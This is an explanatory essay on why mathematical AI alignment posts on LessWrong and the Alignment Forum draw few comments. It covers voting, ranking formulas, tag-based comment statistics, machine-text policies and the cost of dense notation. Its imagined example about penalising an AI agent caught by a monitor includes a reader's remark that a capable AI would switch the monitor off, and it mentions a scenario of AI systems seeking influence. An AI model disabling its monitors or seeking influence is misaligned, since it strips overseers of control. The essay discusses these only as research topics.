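# Why technical and mathematical alignment posts get few comments on public forums

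## How alignment posts are published, voted on and discussed

AI alignment is research aimed at making advanced AI systems pursue what people want. Alignment researchers publish at conferences, but they also post on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where they can share a proof or an experiment within minutes of finishing it and readers can reply underneath. Regular users often complain that posts containing theorems get some votes and perhaps a thank-you, while posts about what governments should do get long arguments. To judge that complaint, a newcomer needs to know how the sites work and what kind of reply technical authors hope for.

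### Two sites on one database

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality, which its users define as habits of reasoning that lead to true beliefs and good decisions. He had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and many early readers shared both interests. Much of the site is now about AI. Users published 748 posts in November 2025, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs both sites, but about 212 of those came from participants in a residential writing programme that asked them to post every day.

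The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 as a narrower place for alignment researchers. Its developers thought that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but they chose a forum for its "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) lists the advantages as immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality", which it equates with peer review, with readers' votes doing some of the work of referees.

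The founders also wanted the Forum to teach people the field. Lightcone recalled in December 2025 that learning the field from public material in 2017 took more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all, because a few researchers shared the core ideas mainly in conversation. Lightcone estimates that by 2020, many people could get started by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best posts. These estimates don't show how well the Forum works as a substitute for peer review.

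The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share their code, user accounts and database. Everything posted on the Forum appears automatically on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post or comment appears on the Forum only if a Forum member or an administrator promotes it. Most LessWrong content never reaches the Forum. Because comments need promotion too, a post on both sites can have a fuller discussion on LessWrong than Forum readers see.

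The Forum had only 50 to 100 members according to its 2021 FAQ. Members can post and comment without review and can promote other people's work. Working professionally in alignment does not guarantee membership. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* is a complaint from an academic who had applied three times and got an answer only through a personal contact. An administrator replied that members are closer to curators than to authors, and that most people with posts on the Forum are not members. When the developers consulted researchers at the start, the researchers said almost unanimously that they would not take part in an open forum, because open forums fill up with poor comments. The academic had also been unable to reply to comments on a post they had co-written on the Forum. This was a bug, which the administrator promised to fix, but that did not resolve the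 academic's broader complaint that taking part as an outsider felt like waiting and hoping.

Outsiders can post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes the piece to the Forum or, since August 2021, submit it to the Forum directly. The administrators promise to decide within three days and to give at least a one-sentence explanation if they refuse. Once a post is on the Forum, its author can answer comments on it there.

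LessWrong is far more open. Anyone can make an account, though moderators check each new user's first post or comment before it goes live. In *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, the lead moderator warns that standards are particularly high for newcomers who write about AI, and advises anyone submitting a long first post to open with a clear introduction so that moderators can quickly see its point. The site tightened its rules again in 2026. *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* requires authors to put text from a language model in a labelled block. Detection software rejects posts that score too high for unlabelled machine text, and first-time users face a near-ban on machine text. In its 2025 account, Lightcone said that the volume of new content had more than tripled and that much of it broke the policy then in place on AI text.

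### Votes, tags, curation and pingbacks

Readers respond to a post mostly by voting. An upvote means "more of this" and a downvote "less of this". Karma is the net score, and votes are weighted. Users who have earned more karma have stronger votes, and any user can cast a strong vote by holding the button down. Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, notes in the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019, with later updates) that a post's karma is therefore usually higher than the number of people who voted on it. The November 2025 posts from outside the writing programme averaged 27.8 karma. Comments also have a separate agreement vote, so a reader can upvote a good argument while disagreeing with its conclusion.

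Posts on the Alignment Forum have a second score, which comes only from users with voting rights there. LessWrong displays this score beside an omega sign, with a warning that the content may be especially technical. When the FAQ first appeared, Ruby was pressing for an easy way for uninterested users to filter out such posts.

Readers can vote on a post in a second without giving reasons, so neither the author nor later readers can tell why it got its score. A mathematical post with forty points might have been upvoted by several experts who followed the proof and liked it, or by a larger number of people who read the introduction and approved of the project.

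Karma also affects who sees a post, since the list of latest posts favours items that are recent and well liked. A post that gets few upvotes early can drop down the list before the right reader sees it. Moderators sort posts into "frontpage" posts, which visitors see by default, and "personal" posts, which they do not. A frontpage post should be relevant to the site's main interests, be unlikely to become outdated, and try to explain rather than persuade. Moderators curate about three frontpage posts a week. A curated post gets a star and is emailed to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, over half of whom typically open the message. Posts are also tagged by topic, such as interpretability or decision theory, and the site's Concepts page indexes these topics, so a specialist can find a post long after it has left the front page.

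Pingbacks can record uses of a post that don't appear in its comments. When a later post links to an earlier one, the site lists the link, called a pingback, at the foot of the earlier post. A LessWrong developer counted pingbacks in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* to find neglected work for the site's annual review. MIRI's "Death With Dignity" post, a bleak statement of strategy from 2022, had 334 karma and 73 pingbacks. The posts that linked to it had 8,134 karma in total, an average of 111 each, so many well-received posts had referred to it in some way. The count does not distinguish posts that build on an idea from those that attack it or mention it in passing.

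### Four kinds of post

A technical post is one whose main claim rests on a proof, a formal definition or a detailed experiment. PulseAugur's *Alignment Forum* page, an automatic news listing, includes a mathematical one on estimating the expectations of random products, the average value of several random quantities multiplied together. The usual method is to draw many random samples and take the mean. The researchers look for methods that do as well by analysing the structure of the problem instead. To dispute such a result, a reader has to follow the derivation or find a case where the estimate fails.

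Other technical posts are empirical. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum studied small neural networks that first memorise their training examples and then, much later in training, learn to handle new ones correctly. They worked out the algorithm that one network had learned for modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and found that the algorithm uses trigonometric identities. Checking this means examining the experiments and ideally rerunning them.

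In a conceptual post, the author argues in ordinary words, without proofs or experiments, about how AI systems would think or behave. Paul Christiano's well-known *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world that goes wrong gradually. As machines get better at whatever people can measure, people lose the ability to get what they care about, and some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Strategy posts are about what people, laboratories or governments should do about AI, or about how events will go. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones argued that companies could already build far more powerful systems than any in existence just by spending more on them.

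Many posts mix these elements, so they have to be sorted by what their main claim rests on. For example, a forecast that includes a chart still counts as a strategy post.

The Forum's developers name both Christiano's post and Jones's among its top-voted. The third post they name, *Embedded Agents*, is a hand-drawn introduction to a mathematical research programme and also has no proofs. Yet the Forum's first users said they wanted technical work. The developers asked people invited to the test version how often they would like to see various types of content, on a scale where 4 meant once every week or two and 5 meant a third of all posts. The 34 who replied gave new theoretical research an average of 4.4, new machine-learning research 4.2, informal discussion of research methods and assumptions 4.1, and forecasting 2.2. The survey was small, its respondents were unusually interested in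 the subject, and wanting to see a proof takes much less commitment than offering to check one. But the result counts against the simplest explanation for quiet comment sections, that the Forum's intended readers never cared for technical posts.

### What a useful comment does

A substantive comment here means one that engages with a specific claim, step, definition or result in the post. It can be short, phrased as a question, or mistaken. Technical authors mostly want one kind of substantive comment, which is easiest to show with an imagined post.

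Suppose an author posts a theorem about deterring an AI agent from forbidden actions. The agent gains *g* from such an action if nobody notices. A monitor catches the action with probability *p*, and the trainers then impose a penalty *L*. The agent's expected gain is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, which is negative when *L* exceeds *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The author has tested a monitor that catches 90% of forbidden actions on average, sets *g* at 1, and concludes that any penalty above about 0.11 will deter the agent.

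One reader replies that the post should not use the average, because the agent chooses which forbidden action to take. If the monitor catches one type of action only 10% of the time, the agent will pick that type, and the penalty then has to exceed 9. This comment is a detail review, meaning feedback on whether the work is correct and well done. The inequality still holds, but the conclusion about this monitor no longer follows, and the author now knows to replace the average with the worst case.

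Another reader replies that an AI system capable enough to be dangerous would switch the monitor off, so research on penalties is a distraction. This starts a priority dispute, a discussion of whether the line of research is worth pursuing at all. The objection may well be right, and if so, it matters more than the slip about averages. But the reader could have written it after seeing only the title, and it doesn't help the author find out whether the theorem holds. Forum users made much the same distinction while debating whether the field needed a formal review process.

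A dispute about research priorities can still be substantive. In "Your definition assumes the agent cannot touch the monitor, and that excludes the case I worry about", the commenter identifies a premise, so the author can answer the objection or weaken the premise. "Penalties are a dead end" contains no specific objection for the author to address. A count of comments would weight these two and the remark about averages equally.

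### Authors without a research group

A lack of comments matters less to authors who get feedback elsewhere. A doctoral student normally has a supervisor who reads drafts, a group that meets to criticize unfinished work, and someone nearby to ask whether a lemma looks plausible. Staff at an AI company or a research institute have colleagues and usually some internal review. By the time these people post on a forum, others have often already gone through the argument, and public comments supplement that earlier feedback.

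Unaffiliated authors do alignment research without an employer, supervisor or research group that gives them regular feedback. Some are students in other fields, some live on short grants, and some work in the evenings after an unrelated job. They can submit papers to conferences, but referees see only the finished paper and can't warn them early in a project that the main definition is flawed.

The forums are meant to fill part of this gap. The Alignment Forum's rule of thumb is that anything a researcher would bring up at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab belongs there. Its developers recommend LessWrong as the best place for people with no professional or social tie to the established institutions to start contributing and get feedback. But LessWrong users have no duty to reply, whereas a colleague in a lab generally answers when spoken to.

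## What the comment counts show and what they leave out

Most posts on LessWrong get only a handful of comments, whatever their subject. A May 2026 crawl of the site's public posts, available as a dataset on Hugging Face, contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. The mean is 19.7 comments per post, but the median is 4, and 26.3% of posts have none.

The mean is almost five times the median because a minority of posts have very long threads, the longest with 2,001 comments. The half of posts with the fewest comments contains about 22,970 posts. Of these, 12,059 have no comments and the other 10,900 or so have at most four each, so this half has fewer than 44,000 comments, or under 5% of the total. Someone who visits LessWrong for the discussions will spend nearly all their time in the other half. Three comments is close to what a typical post gets, but an author who gets three on a theorem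 may well compare that with the threads they remember.

These figures cover all subjects and nearly two decades of comments. They include 2,095 event announcements and 5,516 links to material elsewhere, but leave out the short notes that users can post without writing a full article. The crawl doesn't label posts as technical or strategic. Codex, an AI coding tool, generated the description that gives the statistics. The mean can be calculated from the totals, but checking the median would require the data.

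### The silence after infra-Bayesian physicalism

On 30 November 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel posted *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a formal theory of how an agent should reason about a universe that contains the agent itself. Standard theories of ideal agents draw a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment, which observations and actions cross. Physics has no such boundary, so if a physical theory describes a quantum wavefunction, for example, something has to translate that into the pixels the agent's camera records.

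Kosoy and Appel's agent has joint beliefs about physical states and about what computer programs output. The bridge transform, a mathematical operation, then determines which programs the universe is running, and the agent locates itself by finding the inputs on which the universe runs the agent's source code. The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because it uses sets of probability distributions where a Bayesian would use one. This lets the agent represent uncertainty that it can't put a number on, which Kosoy thinks is unavoidable for an agent smaller than the world it is trying to describe.

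Kosoy's post takes about 42 minutes to read, and the proofs fill two more posts. Five weeks after publication, it had no comments. Kosoy mentioned this on a weekly call for alignment researchers, and the next day Evan R. Murphy wrote about it in *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* (2022). Murphy had learned that the post presented the first formal decision theory to achieve naturalized induction, the field's name for reasoning as a part of the world. This had been an open problem for years. Perhaps people had been busy over the holidays, or few readers could follow the mathematics and those few needed more time. The post may also have dropped off the front page, with nothing linking to it, and everyone forgot about it. One reader replied that they had more or less forgotten it.

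Murphy then looked through about 200 Alignment Forum posts for others in the same position. To qualify, a post had to present original research, have at least 20 karma, be more than two weeks old, and have no comments or pingbacks on the Forum except from its own authors. Murphy published the matches as examples, without claiming to have found every case, and the list prompted one reader to comment on *How DeepMind's generally capable agents were trained*. Murphy did not think every post on the list needed comments, since some might have been straightforward posts that people liked but had nothing to add to.

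Murphy's search showed that well-liked research posts could get no replies on the Forum. It could not show that technical posts get fewer replies than others, because it included only research posts. A post could also be counted as having no replies even if people had discussed it on LessWrong. In the replies to the search, Murphy conceded that counting comments was too crude a measure, since the first comment on a post might not give its author the feedback they needed.

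The infra-Bayesian physicalism post eventually drew 24 comments, six times the site's median, according to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* tag page in May 2026. The two posts of proofs still had none after more than four years.

At least eight of the 24 comments appear to be the authors' own replies and updates. Several readers wrote mainly to say they were lost, and one said they were too confused about infra-Bayesianism to comment. But the thread also has the kind of exchange that technical authors want. One reader asked for a symbol-free explanation of the theory's monotonicity principle, which restricts what an agent can prefer. Kosoy answered that, roughly, the more computations the universe runs, the better. An agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room must rank seeing neither as worst and seeing both as best. The destruction of the universe is therefore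 always the worst possible outcome. The reader objected that people can easily imagine things worse than death, and asked how the theory could then describe humans. Kosoy replied that she didn't know, and listed some possibilities.

Another reader, who had worked through the definitions, asked what the set of physical states added to the formalism, since the calculation seemed to discard it at the end. Kosoy corrected the reader's notation and defended the construction, but while writing the answer she noticed that the framework could perhaps be simplified by removing that set.

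Other people responded to the theory outside the comment section, and their responses don't add to the original post's comment count. In April 2022 Daniel Filan released an episode about the theory on his AI safety research podcast, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. David Matolcsi posted a long and mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in February 2023, and two months later he argued in a separate post that the monotonicity principle is a problem. In 2025 Marcus Ogren posted *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a technical response to the same problem. Ogren's post had 43 karma and no comments in May 2026.

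In 2022 a forum user asked Eliezer Yudkowsky for his opinion of infra-Bayesianism and remarked that it had received very little discussion because very few people could evaluate it. The claim that few people could evaluate it is plausible, given how many commenters said they were lost. Whether it received little discussion depends on where one looks and what one compares it with.

### Comparing tags

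No study appears to have measured whether technical posts get fewer comments than strategy posts. Two analyses come close. In one, a forum user modelled the karma of 189 pieces posted to both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money. The user classed 71 as hypothetical AI safety, 32 as factual and 31 as practical. A hypothetical piece with 100 karma on the sister site tended to have about 150 on LessWrong, compared with about 80 for a factual one. Karma measures votes rather than comments, and the categories don't separate proofs or experiments from other posts.

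The other analysis counted posts and comments by topic on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. AI safety had the most posts but came third in comments, behind two topics about the movement itself. Three tags for criticism of effective altruism were in the top ten for comments but not for posts. So people there argued most about their own community, but the counts don't show how they respond to mathematical work.

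LessWrong's topic tags allow a rough comparison, because each tag page shows the karma and number of comments for every post. The *Agent Foundations* tag covers mostly mathematical research on what agents are and how they reason, and the *Infra-Bayesianism* tag is narrower and more mathematical. Strategy posts come from the *Regulation and AI Risk* and *AI Governance* tags. The table includes 127 posts with 20 or more karma from the first part of the *AI Governance* page, eight of which have no comments, and all posts with that much karma from the other three tags. The *AI Governance* counts date from April 2025 and the rest from May or September 2026.

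| Tag | Posts | Median comments | No comments | 30 or more comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism | 45 | 6 | 22% | 9% |
| Agent Foundations | 163 | 6 | 14% | 6% |
| Regulation and AI Risk | 52 | 9 | 12% | 19% |
| AI Governance | 127 | 10 | 6% | 15% |

A typical regulation post gets three or four more comments than a typical agent foundations post, which is the direction people complain about. The difference is much larger among the longest threads. Regulation posts have a mean of about 22 comments and agent foundations posts about 9. Three posts account for 40% of all comments in the regulation group: Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (182), a user's request to be convinced that humanity is doomed (141), and *AGI in sight* (135). The longest thread in the agent foundations group has 60. A regular reader could easily think that strategy posts in general get long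 arguments, though only a few do.

The result also depends on the karma threshold. With every post included, the regulation tag has a median of 2 comments and 39% of its posts have none, while the infra-Bayesianism tag has a median of 3 and 36% have none. The regulation tag includes many posts with a karma of about 1 that hardly anyone seems to have read. Eleven of the 69 infra-Bayesianism posts are appendices of proofs, none of which has any comments. Without those appendices, the tag has a median of 4 and 24% of its posts have none, almost exactly the figures for LessWrong as a whole.

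Tags are also a poor guide to a post's type. The agent foundations page includes fellowship announcements and many conceptual essays, and the infra-Bayesianism page includes podcast transcripts and a job advertisement. Of the 45 infra-Bayesianism posts above the threshold, about 18 seem from their titles to present new mathematics. These have a median of 3.5 comments, and six have none. But the strategy tags also include reading lists and news links that give readers little to argue with, so filtering only the technical tags would make the comparison unfair.

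People who sort posts by hand can disagree about what belongs in a category. In a 2025 discussion under *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, judged 34% of a list of recent AI posts to be clearly about governance. A second user read the titles on the same list and got 12–15%. Habryka had counted anything relevant to policy, while the other user had counted only posts directly about it. A disagreement that large could hide a difference of three or four comments.

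### Holding karma and author fixed

Posts with more karma have more comments, and some strategy posts have a lot of karma. The next table groups the same posts by karma and gives the median number of comments in each band. The governance figures are approximate, and the smallest group has only 12 posts.

| Karma | Agent Foundations | Regulation and AI Risk | AI Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–49 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
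| 50–99 | 11 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 100 or more | 18 | 26.5 | 25 |

Much of the gap disappears in the lower two bands. Between 50 and 99 karma, agent foundations posts get about as many comments as strategy posts. Judging by their titles, about sixteen of these agent foundations posts seem to rest on a theorem or a formal definition, and they also have a median of 11 comments. Both strategy tags are clearly ahead only above 100 karma.

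Being technical may reduce comments more than the table shows, because comparing posts with equal karma leaves out part of the effect. If hard notation puts readers off, they neither vote nor comment, and the post ends up in a lower karma band, where its comment count looks normal. The table does suggest that readers who get far enough into a mathematical post to upvote it are about as willing to comment as readers of other posts, at least until the karma gets high. The bigger loss of comments may come from people who never read the post.

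An author's fame is easier to control for, because one author's posts on different subjects can be compared. Kosoy is well known on the site, with more than 9,000 karma by June 2025, according to her author page, *Vanessa Kosoy*. Her question about which skincare products have evidence behind them had 120 karma and 48 comments, while her infra-Bayesian physicalism post had 114 karma and 23 comments. Her marriage vows had 84 karma and 53 comments, while a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-making had 77 karma and 4 comments. Her critical review of a disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky drew 40 comments.

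These posts have the same author and roughly the same karma, but the mathematical ones got far fewer comments. Still, the skincare post was a question, so readers were being asked to reply, and almost anyone can have a view on wedding vows. The comparison also covers only one author, whose mathematics is unusually demanding even for this site. The review of Christiano and Yudkowsky is a fairer match because it is about alignment, and the mathematical posts still got fewer comments than it did.

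### Length, age and double counting

The mathematical posts are often long, and a reader who gives up halfway will probably not comment. But Grace's post on slowing down AI takes 38 minutes to read, nearly as long as the infra-Bayesian physicalism post, and has the most comments of any post in the regulation group. Readers can skim a long argument in ordinary words and find a claim to dispute, but if they miss a definition early in a proof, they will have more trouble following the rest.

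Older posts have had more time to collect comments, which can take more than a year to arrive. Brittany Gelb posted an introduction to reinforcement learning for people studying infra-Bayesianism on LessWrong in May 2025. It had no comments a year later, but nine by September 2026. Over the same summer, another of Gelb's introductions went from 8 comments to 15, and a third post went from none to 4. The first post would have counted as neglected under Murphy's two-week cutoff, and even under a one-year cutoff.

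The AI Alignment Forum's *Agent Foundations* page shows far fewer comments than LessWrong's for the same posts, because LessWrong comments reach the Forum only when someone promotes them. *Why Agent Foundations?*, a conceptual post by John Wentworth, has 24 comments on the Forum and 60 on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* has 5 and 44. Across seven posts that appear on both pages, the Forum shows 54 comments and LessWrong 179, so an author who checks only the Forum will see less than a third of the discussion. The Forum count is from an earlier date, but most of these posts were already years old by then.

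Some strategy posts probably get more discussion than their LessWrong comment counts show. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long analyses of AI policy, publishes on his own blog and copies the posts to LessWrong, so readers may comment on the blog instead. His guide to a California AI bill has 18 comments on LessWrong, and his piece on another bill has 2. Including these two posts in the comparison probably makes strategy posts look less discussed than they are.

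Authors' replies also make threads look longer. When one reader asks four questions and the author answers each, the page shows eight comments from two people. That may be exactly what the author wanted, but the tag pages don't distinguish it from eight readers checking the work. The full crawl records who wrote each comment, so someone with access to it could tell the two apart. They could also remove the authors' replies, match posts by year and karma, and have several people sort a random sample by type without seeing the comment counts. This would be a modest project and would settle most of what the tag pages leave uncertain.

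### Technical posts with long threads

Some technical posts get long discussions. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, about defining mathematically how strongly a system steers the world, has 37 comments but only 53 karma. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, about an old result on whether a good controller must contain a model of what it controls, has 30 comments. The introduction to Kosoy and Appel's original infra-Bayesianism sequence has 62, as many as some of the busier strategy posts.

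There is less evidence about empirical work. On LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page, which covers research into what happens inside neural networks, six experimental posts with between 47 and 214 karma have 4, 6, 9, 11, 26 and 34 comments. The post with 34 comments reports that a standard way of breaking up the matrices inside a language model yields parts that people can interpret. The post with 26 is Neel Nanda's study of a network trained on the board game Othello. Six posts, most of them popular, are too few to show how many comments experimental posts usually get.

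On the same page, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* questions whether such research will make AI safer. It has 93 comments on LessWrong, almost three times as many as the most commented of the six experiments, though it also has more karma than any of them. Agent foundations shows a similar contrast. Cole Wyeth's *"We are confused about agency"*, a three-minute essay about the state of the field, has 56 karma and 37 comments. Kosoy's three papers on predicting sequences, posted between April and September 2026, have 82, 41 and 17 karma, and two comments in total.

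## How posts lose readers before anyone can comment

Agent foundations posts with 50 to 99 karma get about as many comments as strategy posts in the same range. Much of the shortage therefore probably comes from people who never see a mathematical post or don't read it to the end.

### How the front page trades karma against age

Since its relaunch, LessWrong has ranked new posts with a formula borrowed from Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. The developers explained it in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, an announcement from about 2024:

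score = karma / (age + *b*)^*a*

The constant *b* stops a brand-new post from getting an enormous score, and *a* sets how heavily age counts against a post. The announcement doesn't give LessWrong's values for either. Hacker News has used 2 hours for *b* and 1.8 for *a*, which are good enough for an illustration.

Suppose a careful reader spends five evenings on a post with a long proof, and by the time she finishes, the post is 120 hours old and has 60 karma. With Hacker News's constants, a 12-hour-old post needs only 2 karma to rank above it. With a weaker age penalty, *a* = 1, the newer post would need 7. She can still comment, but few other people are likely to be reading the post by then.

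A late comment can bring an old post back into view, because the front page also has a Recent Discussion list. In 2025, *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* announced that the developers were testing a personalised feed that users can choose to replace that list. One user complained in *How do you read Less Wrong* that the Feed redesign had removed the option of seeing all new posts and comments in reverse chronological order. A chronological list gives a post with no votes the same space as any other.

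Early votes matter because karma affects how many people see a post and can then upvote it. Suppose two equally good posts appear in the same hour, and two users with strong votes happen to be online and like one of them. That post moves up the list, where more people see it and some upvote it, while the other slides down before many people have seen it. *Sort forum posts by*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes such effects as information cascades and suggests hiding each post's author and karma for the first 24 hours or so. Readers would then spread more evenly over the new posts, and second-day scores would depend less on luck and on the author's popularity.

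Ranking that favors early votes may hurt mathematical posts more than others, though nobody seems to have measured this. Someone who likes a strategy post can vote after ten minutes, but a reader who won't upvote a theorem until she has checked the proof may vote on the fifth day, when one more vote hardly raises the post's rank.

The developers had come to think that the formula had too many drawbacks. It showed almost nothing but recent posts and led people to discuss whatever was newest, while authors were writing about increasingly specialised subjects. They therefore made a mixed list, called Enriched, the default for logged-in users. Half of its posts come from the formula and half from a recommendation engine that uses each user's history. This leaves little room for new posts. One user counted about 15 rows in the front-page list, so the formula would fill seven or eight. In November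 2025, LessWrong users published about 18 posts a day, not counting those from the writing programme.

The recommended half could give a mathematical post that got little attention in its first week another chance. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, a developer's comment under the announcement, explains that the engine has to take half its picks from posts more than a year old and 30% from those between 30 days and a year old. But the engine learns from whether people click on a post, scroll as far as the comments, and vote. In an early test, a randomly assigned group of users clicked 20–30% more often than a control group, but the developer found that the engine did this by showing the most clickbait-like posts. Forcing it to use older posts helped, but reduced clicks. The developer still rated its personalisation at only 6 out of 10. A post with a title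 like "Infra-Bayesian physicalism" will probably do badly in such a system unless the engine is good at finding the few users who would want to read it.

The engine was also meant to leave out posts that a user had already opened. That makes sense for a short essay, but less for a proof that a reader has put aside to finish later. The developers later found that users clicked on about 10% of recommendations for posts they had opened without scrolling to the end, compared with about 4% for others. They expected to try recommending some of the unfinished posts again.

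### Competition from other AI posts

In 2021 none of LessWrong's six broadest topics accounted for more than 30% of its posts, according to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post by a member of the site's team. The number of AI posts jumped in April 2022, while the other topics stayed about level. That month Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity", and around the same time Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an image generator. New training programmes were also bringing more people into full-time alignment work. Before long, AI posts often filled almost the whole front page.

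A specialist who relies on LessWrong's front page has to notice the few mathematical posts among all the others. By August 2026 the AI tag had 20,017 posts, compared with 8,043 for world modelling (posts about how the world works) and 5,966 for rationality, according to the topic list on GreaterWrong, an independently run site for reading LessWrong. AI Governance had 1,132 posts. Interpretability had 1,493, so at least one kind of empirical work is common. Mathematical work is much rarer. Agent Foundations had 345 posts, about one for every 58 with the AI tag, and Infra-Bayesianism had 74.

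LessWrong adds karma to rationality and world modelling posts when it ranks them. The team introduced this default when AI seemed likely to crowd out everything else. An alignment post with neither tag therefore starts at a slight disadvantage in the ranking. Users can change the settings to boost any tag, which helps specialists who know what to look for and take the time to do so.

The increase has changed how some people read the posts they open. One reader commented in 2022 that there was so much AI content that they read almost none of it. When they skimmed a post, it usually seemed to cover something they had already thought about. Most LessWrong posts don't cite earlier work or explain how they relate to it, as an academic paper would, so the reader couldn't tell whether the author had a new idea, was explaining a known one better, or had unknowingly reinvented it. The reader normally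 gave up then.

Readers have a harder time telling whether a post's ideas are new when it is built on new definitions. They can mistake an old idea in new symbols for an original one, or an original result for a relabelling of something familiar. They may have to work through several definitions to find out which they are reading.

### Machine-written submissions

When LessWrong adopted its first rules on AI writing in March 2025, the moderators were getting four or five machine-written posts a day. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time authors from using any AI text. Established users could use AI if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the post, and spent at least a minute on every 50 words.

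The LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* in 2025 that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about having discovered some emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. A colleague counted an average closer to eight a day over the previous month, up from less than one a day previously. Chatbots may have caused some of the increase. When another user asked several of them where to publish such a discovery, they all suggested LessWrong.

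Eight months later these posts had become less common, but a newer kind was harder to judge. The author would describe months of machine-learning experiments done with ChatGPT, such as ablations, which remove part of a network to see what changes. The newer posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. In a couple of cases the moderators disagreed about whether the work was legitimate.

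Moderators have only a few minutes for each new user, so they can't rerun an experiment. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, one moderator said that cues from writing style were very helpful for that reason. This is bad for an unknown author with a real experiment, because an honest but dense first post can look much like the newer machine-written ones.

Some people say this has already happened to them. *A Constructive Newcomer's Reflection on LessWrong's AI-Writing Policy* describes a first post about mechanisms inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Moderators rejected it, mainly because its style resembled AI writing. The newcomer argues that polished technical prose can get a post rejected before anyone considers its substance, but doesn't say the post was written without AI. Nick Laing, a regular writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, had his first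 LessWrong comment rejected on the same grounds and says he has never used a language model to write or edit a post or comment. His case is more clearly a mistake, but it involved a comment, not a technical post. Nobody knows how often the moderators and their software are wrong. One of the developers considers the software reliable but concedes that the team can't know for certain who wrote each text.

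Limits on language-model use are a further difficulty for authors who aren't native speakers. One wrote that the ideas in their posts were entirely their own, but that they needed a model to check grammar and technical terms. A moderator replied that exceptions would be impractical, since somebody would have to investigate each claim and the team already spent too much time on submissions. The rules in *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* are somewhat more helpful. They advise authors to write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation. Established users can also accept a model's suggestions for a few individual sentences without labelling them, but not rewritten paragraphs. The same update lowered the score at which the software rejects a post and extended automatic rejection to established users.

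Filtering new submissions less might leave unknown authors worse off. The moderators said that if they stopped, readers would downvote the bad submissions heavily and many would leave the site. Those who stayed would have more reason to skip a long technical post by a stranger. One LessWrong user already reports skimming more and reading fewer new authors because of the number of poor posts.

### The cost of following the mathematics

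One reader really wanted to look into Kosoy and Appel's post on infra-Bayesian physicalism when it came out. In a comment under *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*, they explained that the "dense, novel math notation" had made them put it off until they forgot about it. They also had a new baby and a paper to revise for publication, so the notation wasn't the only reason. But a busy person can't skim a 42-minute post full of unfamiliar symbols between other tasks, as they could an ordinary essay, so they wait for a free evening. By then, the post has left the front page and nothing reminds them of it.

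Readers get less use out of learning new notation than standard notation. Anyone who learns the usual symbols for probability can use them to read thousands of papers, but the symbols of infra-Bayesianism are mainly useful for reading more infra-Bayesianism. Learning them makes sense for someone who expects to read several such posts, but much less sense for someone curious about one.

Even standard notation puts off some very active users. Raemon has little background in mathematics and has always found that math-heavy posts take a lot of effort to read. While reading one about hidden backdoors in programs, he asked a language model built into LessWrong what the symbols meant. The answer included the meanings of a curly F, which stood for a class of functions, and *f* ∈ F, which meant that *f* belonged to that class. He was considering a feature that would show such explanations when a reader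 points at a symbol. This would save some looking up, but a reader can know what every symbol stands for and still not see why the author chose the definition.

Many posts also depend on earlier ones. The introduction to the original infra-Bayesianism series drew more than twice as many comments as the later physicalism post, which builds on the same theory. Some readers drop out between instalments. If, hypothetically, 70% of those who finish one part finish the next, only 24% of those who finish the first will finish the fifth. Newcomers who start in the middle have to go back for the definitions.

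Authors often move long proofs into separate posts, which shortens the main post for readers who only want the result. Anyone checking a theorem then has to go back and forth between the post with the statement and definitions and the post with the proof. The infra-Bayesian proof appendices have no comments, although a reader who found a mistake might well report it under the main post.

All this evidence comes from a few people describing their own habits. LessWrong could provide better evidence, because it records whether a reader who opens a post scrolls as far as the comments, but its developers don't seem to have published a comparison of mathematical posts with other kinds. Such a comparison would still overstate how many people follow a proof, since readers can scroll past the equations.

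### Equations and citations in biology

Biologists have better data on a similar problem. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations per page in published papers and examined whether later papers cited the equation-heavy ones less often. They were worried because most biologists do empirical work and rely on theory for testable predictions, yet many empirical papers hardly refer to the relevant theory.

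The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, reported that each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. If that reduction compounds, two extra equations per page would be associated with about 48% fewer. This is consistent with the same report's figure that the most mathematical papers got about half as many citations as those with little or no mathematics. Papers dense with equations did tend to get more citations from other theorists, but the drop in citations from everyone else was larger.

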